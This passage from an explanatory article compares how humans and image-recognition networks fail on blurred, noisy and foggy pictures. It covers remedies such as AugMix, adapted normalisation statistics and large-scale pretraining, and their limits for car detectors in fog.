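Here a is the share of pictures on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected by chance. Two observers who are each right 80 per cent of the time would agree on 68 per cent of pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. Li and colleagues found κ values from 0 to 0.4 between people and networks, similar to those for older networks.

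*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that people's accuracy varied less across distortions than models' accuracy did, and that people's errors matched other people's better than those of almost any model. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (October 2026) found that blur lowered the accuracy of every vision-language model tested. Seven of them, including three frontier models, lost as much accuracy as people did. The human figures come from only four observers.

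Human drivers and driver-assistance software seldom fail on the same things. A supervising driver therefore cannot judge from the view through the windscreen where the software will fail, but an attentive one can catch many of its errors.

These results do not show that a car's detector now matches a driver in fog. The participants and networks named the main object in a still photograph, whereas a driver has to find a small, distant car in a moving scene. The largest models are also hard to run in a car, as Alpamayo R1's slow planning showed.

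### What the remedies reveal

If two remedies correct different weaknesses, their gains should roughly add up. If they correct the same weakness, the second should bring little. Schneider and colleagues' results allow this comparison. AugMix trains a network on mixtures of several altered copies of each photograph, and ResNeXt-101 is a larger network than ResNet-50:

| Network and training | mCE, stored statistics | mCE, statistics from the corrupted images |
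|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.7 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-50, repainted photographs | 69.3 | 59.5 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 65.3 | 51.0 |
| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet only | 66.6 | 56.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, pretrained on 3.5 billion photographs | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| Wider ResNeXt-101, same pretraining | 45.7 | 47.3 |

AugMix alone lowered ResNet-50's error by 11.4 points, and new statistics alone lowered it by 14.5. Together they lowered it by 25.7 points, almost the sum of the two, so they seem to correct different weaknesses. Repainting and new statistics overlapped more, with a joint gain of 17.2 points when their separate gains add up to 21.9. After pretraining on 3.5 billion photographs, new statistics no longer helped, and they made the wider network slightly worse. Pretraining apparently removes the weakness they correct. But as Li and colleagues point out, huge web collections contain blurred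 and noisy pictures, so part of the gain from pretraining may come from training on images like those in the test.

Training on corrupted images helps a network handle some new corruptions much more than others. Yin and colleagues trained networks on all the CIFAR-10 corruptions they could reproduce except one, then tested them on the one they had left out. Accuracy on impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with black or white, rose from 54 to 90 per cent. Accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0 to 90.6 per cent, although AutoAugment reached 94.6, so improvement was possible. Training on other kinds of noise had prepared the networks for impulse noise, but few of the other corruptions were useful preparation for fog.

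The effect on clean-image accuracy varies just as much. ResNet-50 classified 76.1 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly after standard training, 74.6 per cent after training on both ordinary and repainted photographs, and 60.2 per cent after training on repainted photographs alone. On CIFAR-10, training with added noise lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, while AutoAugment raised it by 0.6.

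Adapting normalisation also helps detectors in artificial fog. In *The Norm Must Go On* (2021), adapting YOLOv3, an older detector, during use raised its mAP by 17.7 points at a visibility of 30 metres. *Adapting Object Detectors with Conditional Domain Normalization* (2020) raised a detector's mAP on Foggy Cityscapes from 26.1 to 36.6 by adapting it to foggy images. However, *CD-Buffer* (2026), which proposes a steadier method, found that existing methods performed inconsistently across types and severities of weather.

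Adaptation also takes time and can increase errors. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (November 2026) adjusted normalisation settings in driving models while they processed disturbed recordings. For the SparseDrive model, adaptation did not change the path error in the first five frames, but reduced it from 1.43 to 1.28 metres in frames 31 to 35. Without a stabilising component, adaptation increased the error in frames 21 to 25 from 1.33 to 1.39 metres. Adaptation also means that the car no longer runs exactly the network its manufacturer tested.

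Restoring the image before detection is another way to test these explanations. A fog-removal program receives the same pixels as the detector, so it can add guesses based on its training but no new information about the scene. Such programs partly restored detection performance in *FogDrive*, which suggests that the detector had not used all the information in the original image. General-purpose filters did not significantly help Alpamayo R1.

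### What applies to all networks and what does not

Any perception system trained on examples learns to use whatever features help separate a car from its background in the training images, but training does not directly constrain how the system behaves on other images. A high score in clear weather therefore does not show whether the cues the system relies on will still work in fog. More data and larger networks reduce the number of unfamiliar conditions, but they cannot guarantee good performance in those that remain.

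Most of the specific findings apply only to certain networks, data or training methods. The shape bias of 22 per cent was measured in ResNet-50 with basic training on ImageNet. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same design on satellite and aerial images, it relied more on texture, and on medical images it relied more on colour, so the preference depends heavily on the data. Outdated statistics affect only networks that store them. The trade-off between noise and fog arose from training with one kind of disturbance, and more varied training avoided it.

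The evidence also comes mostly from photographs of single objects with artificial distortions. To find out which weakness a production detector has, its manufacturer would have to repeat these experiments on it with images of distant road users in real fog, and record the raw scores as well as the final detections.
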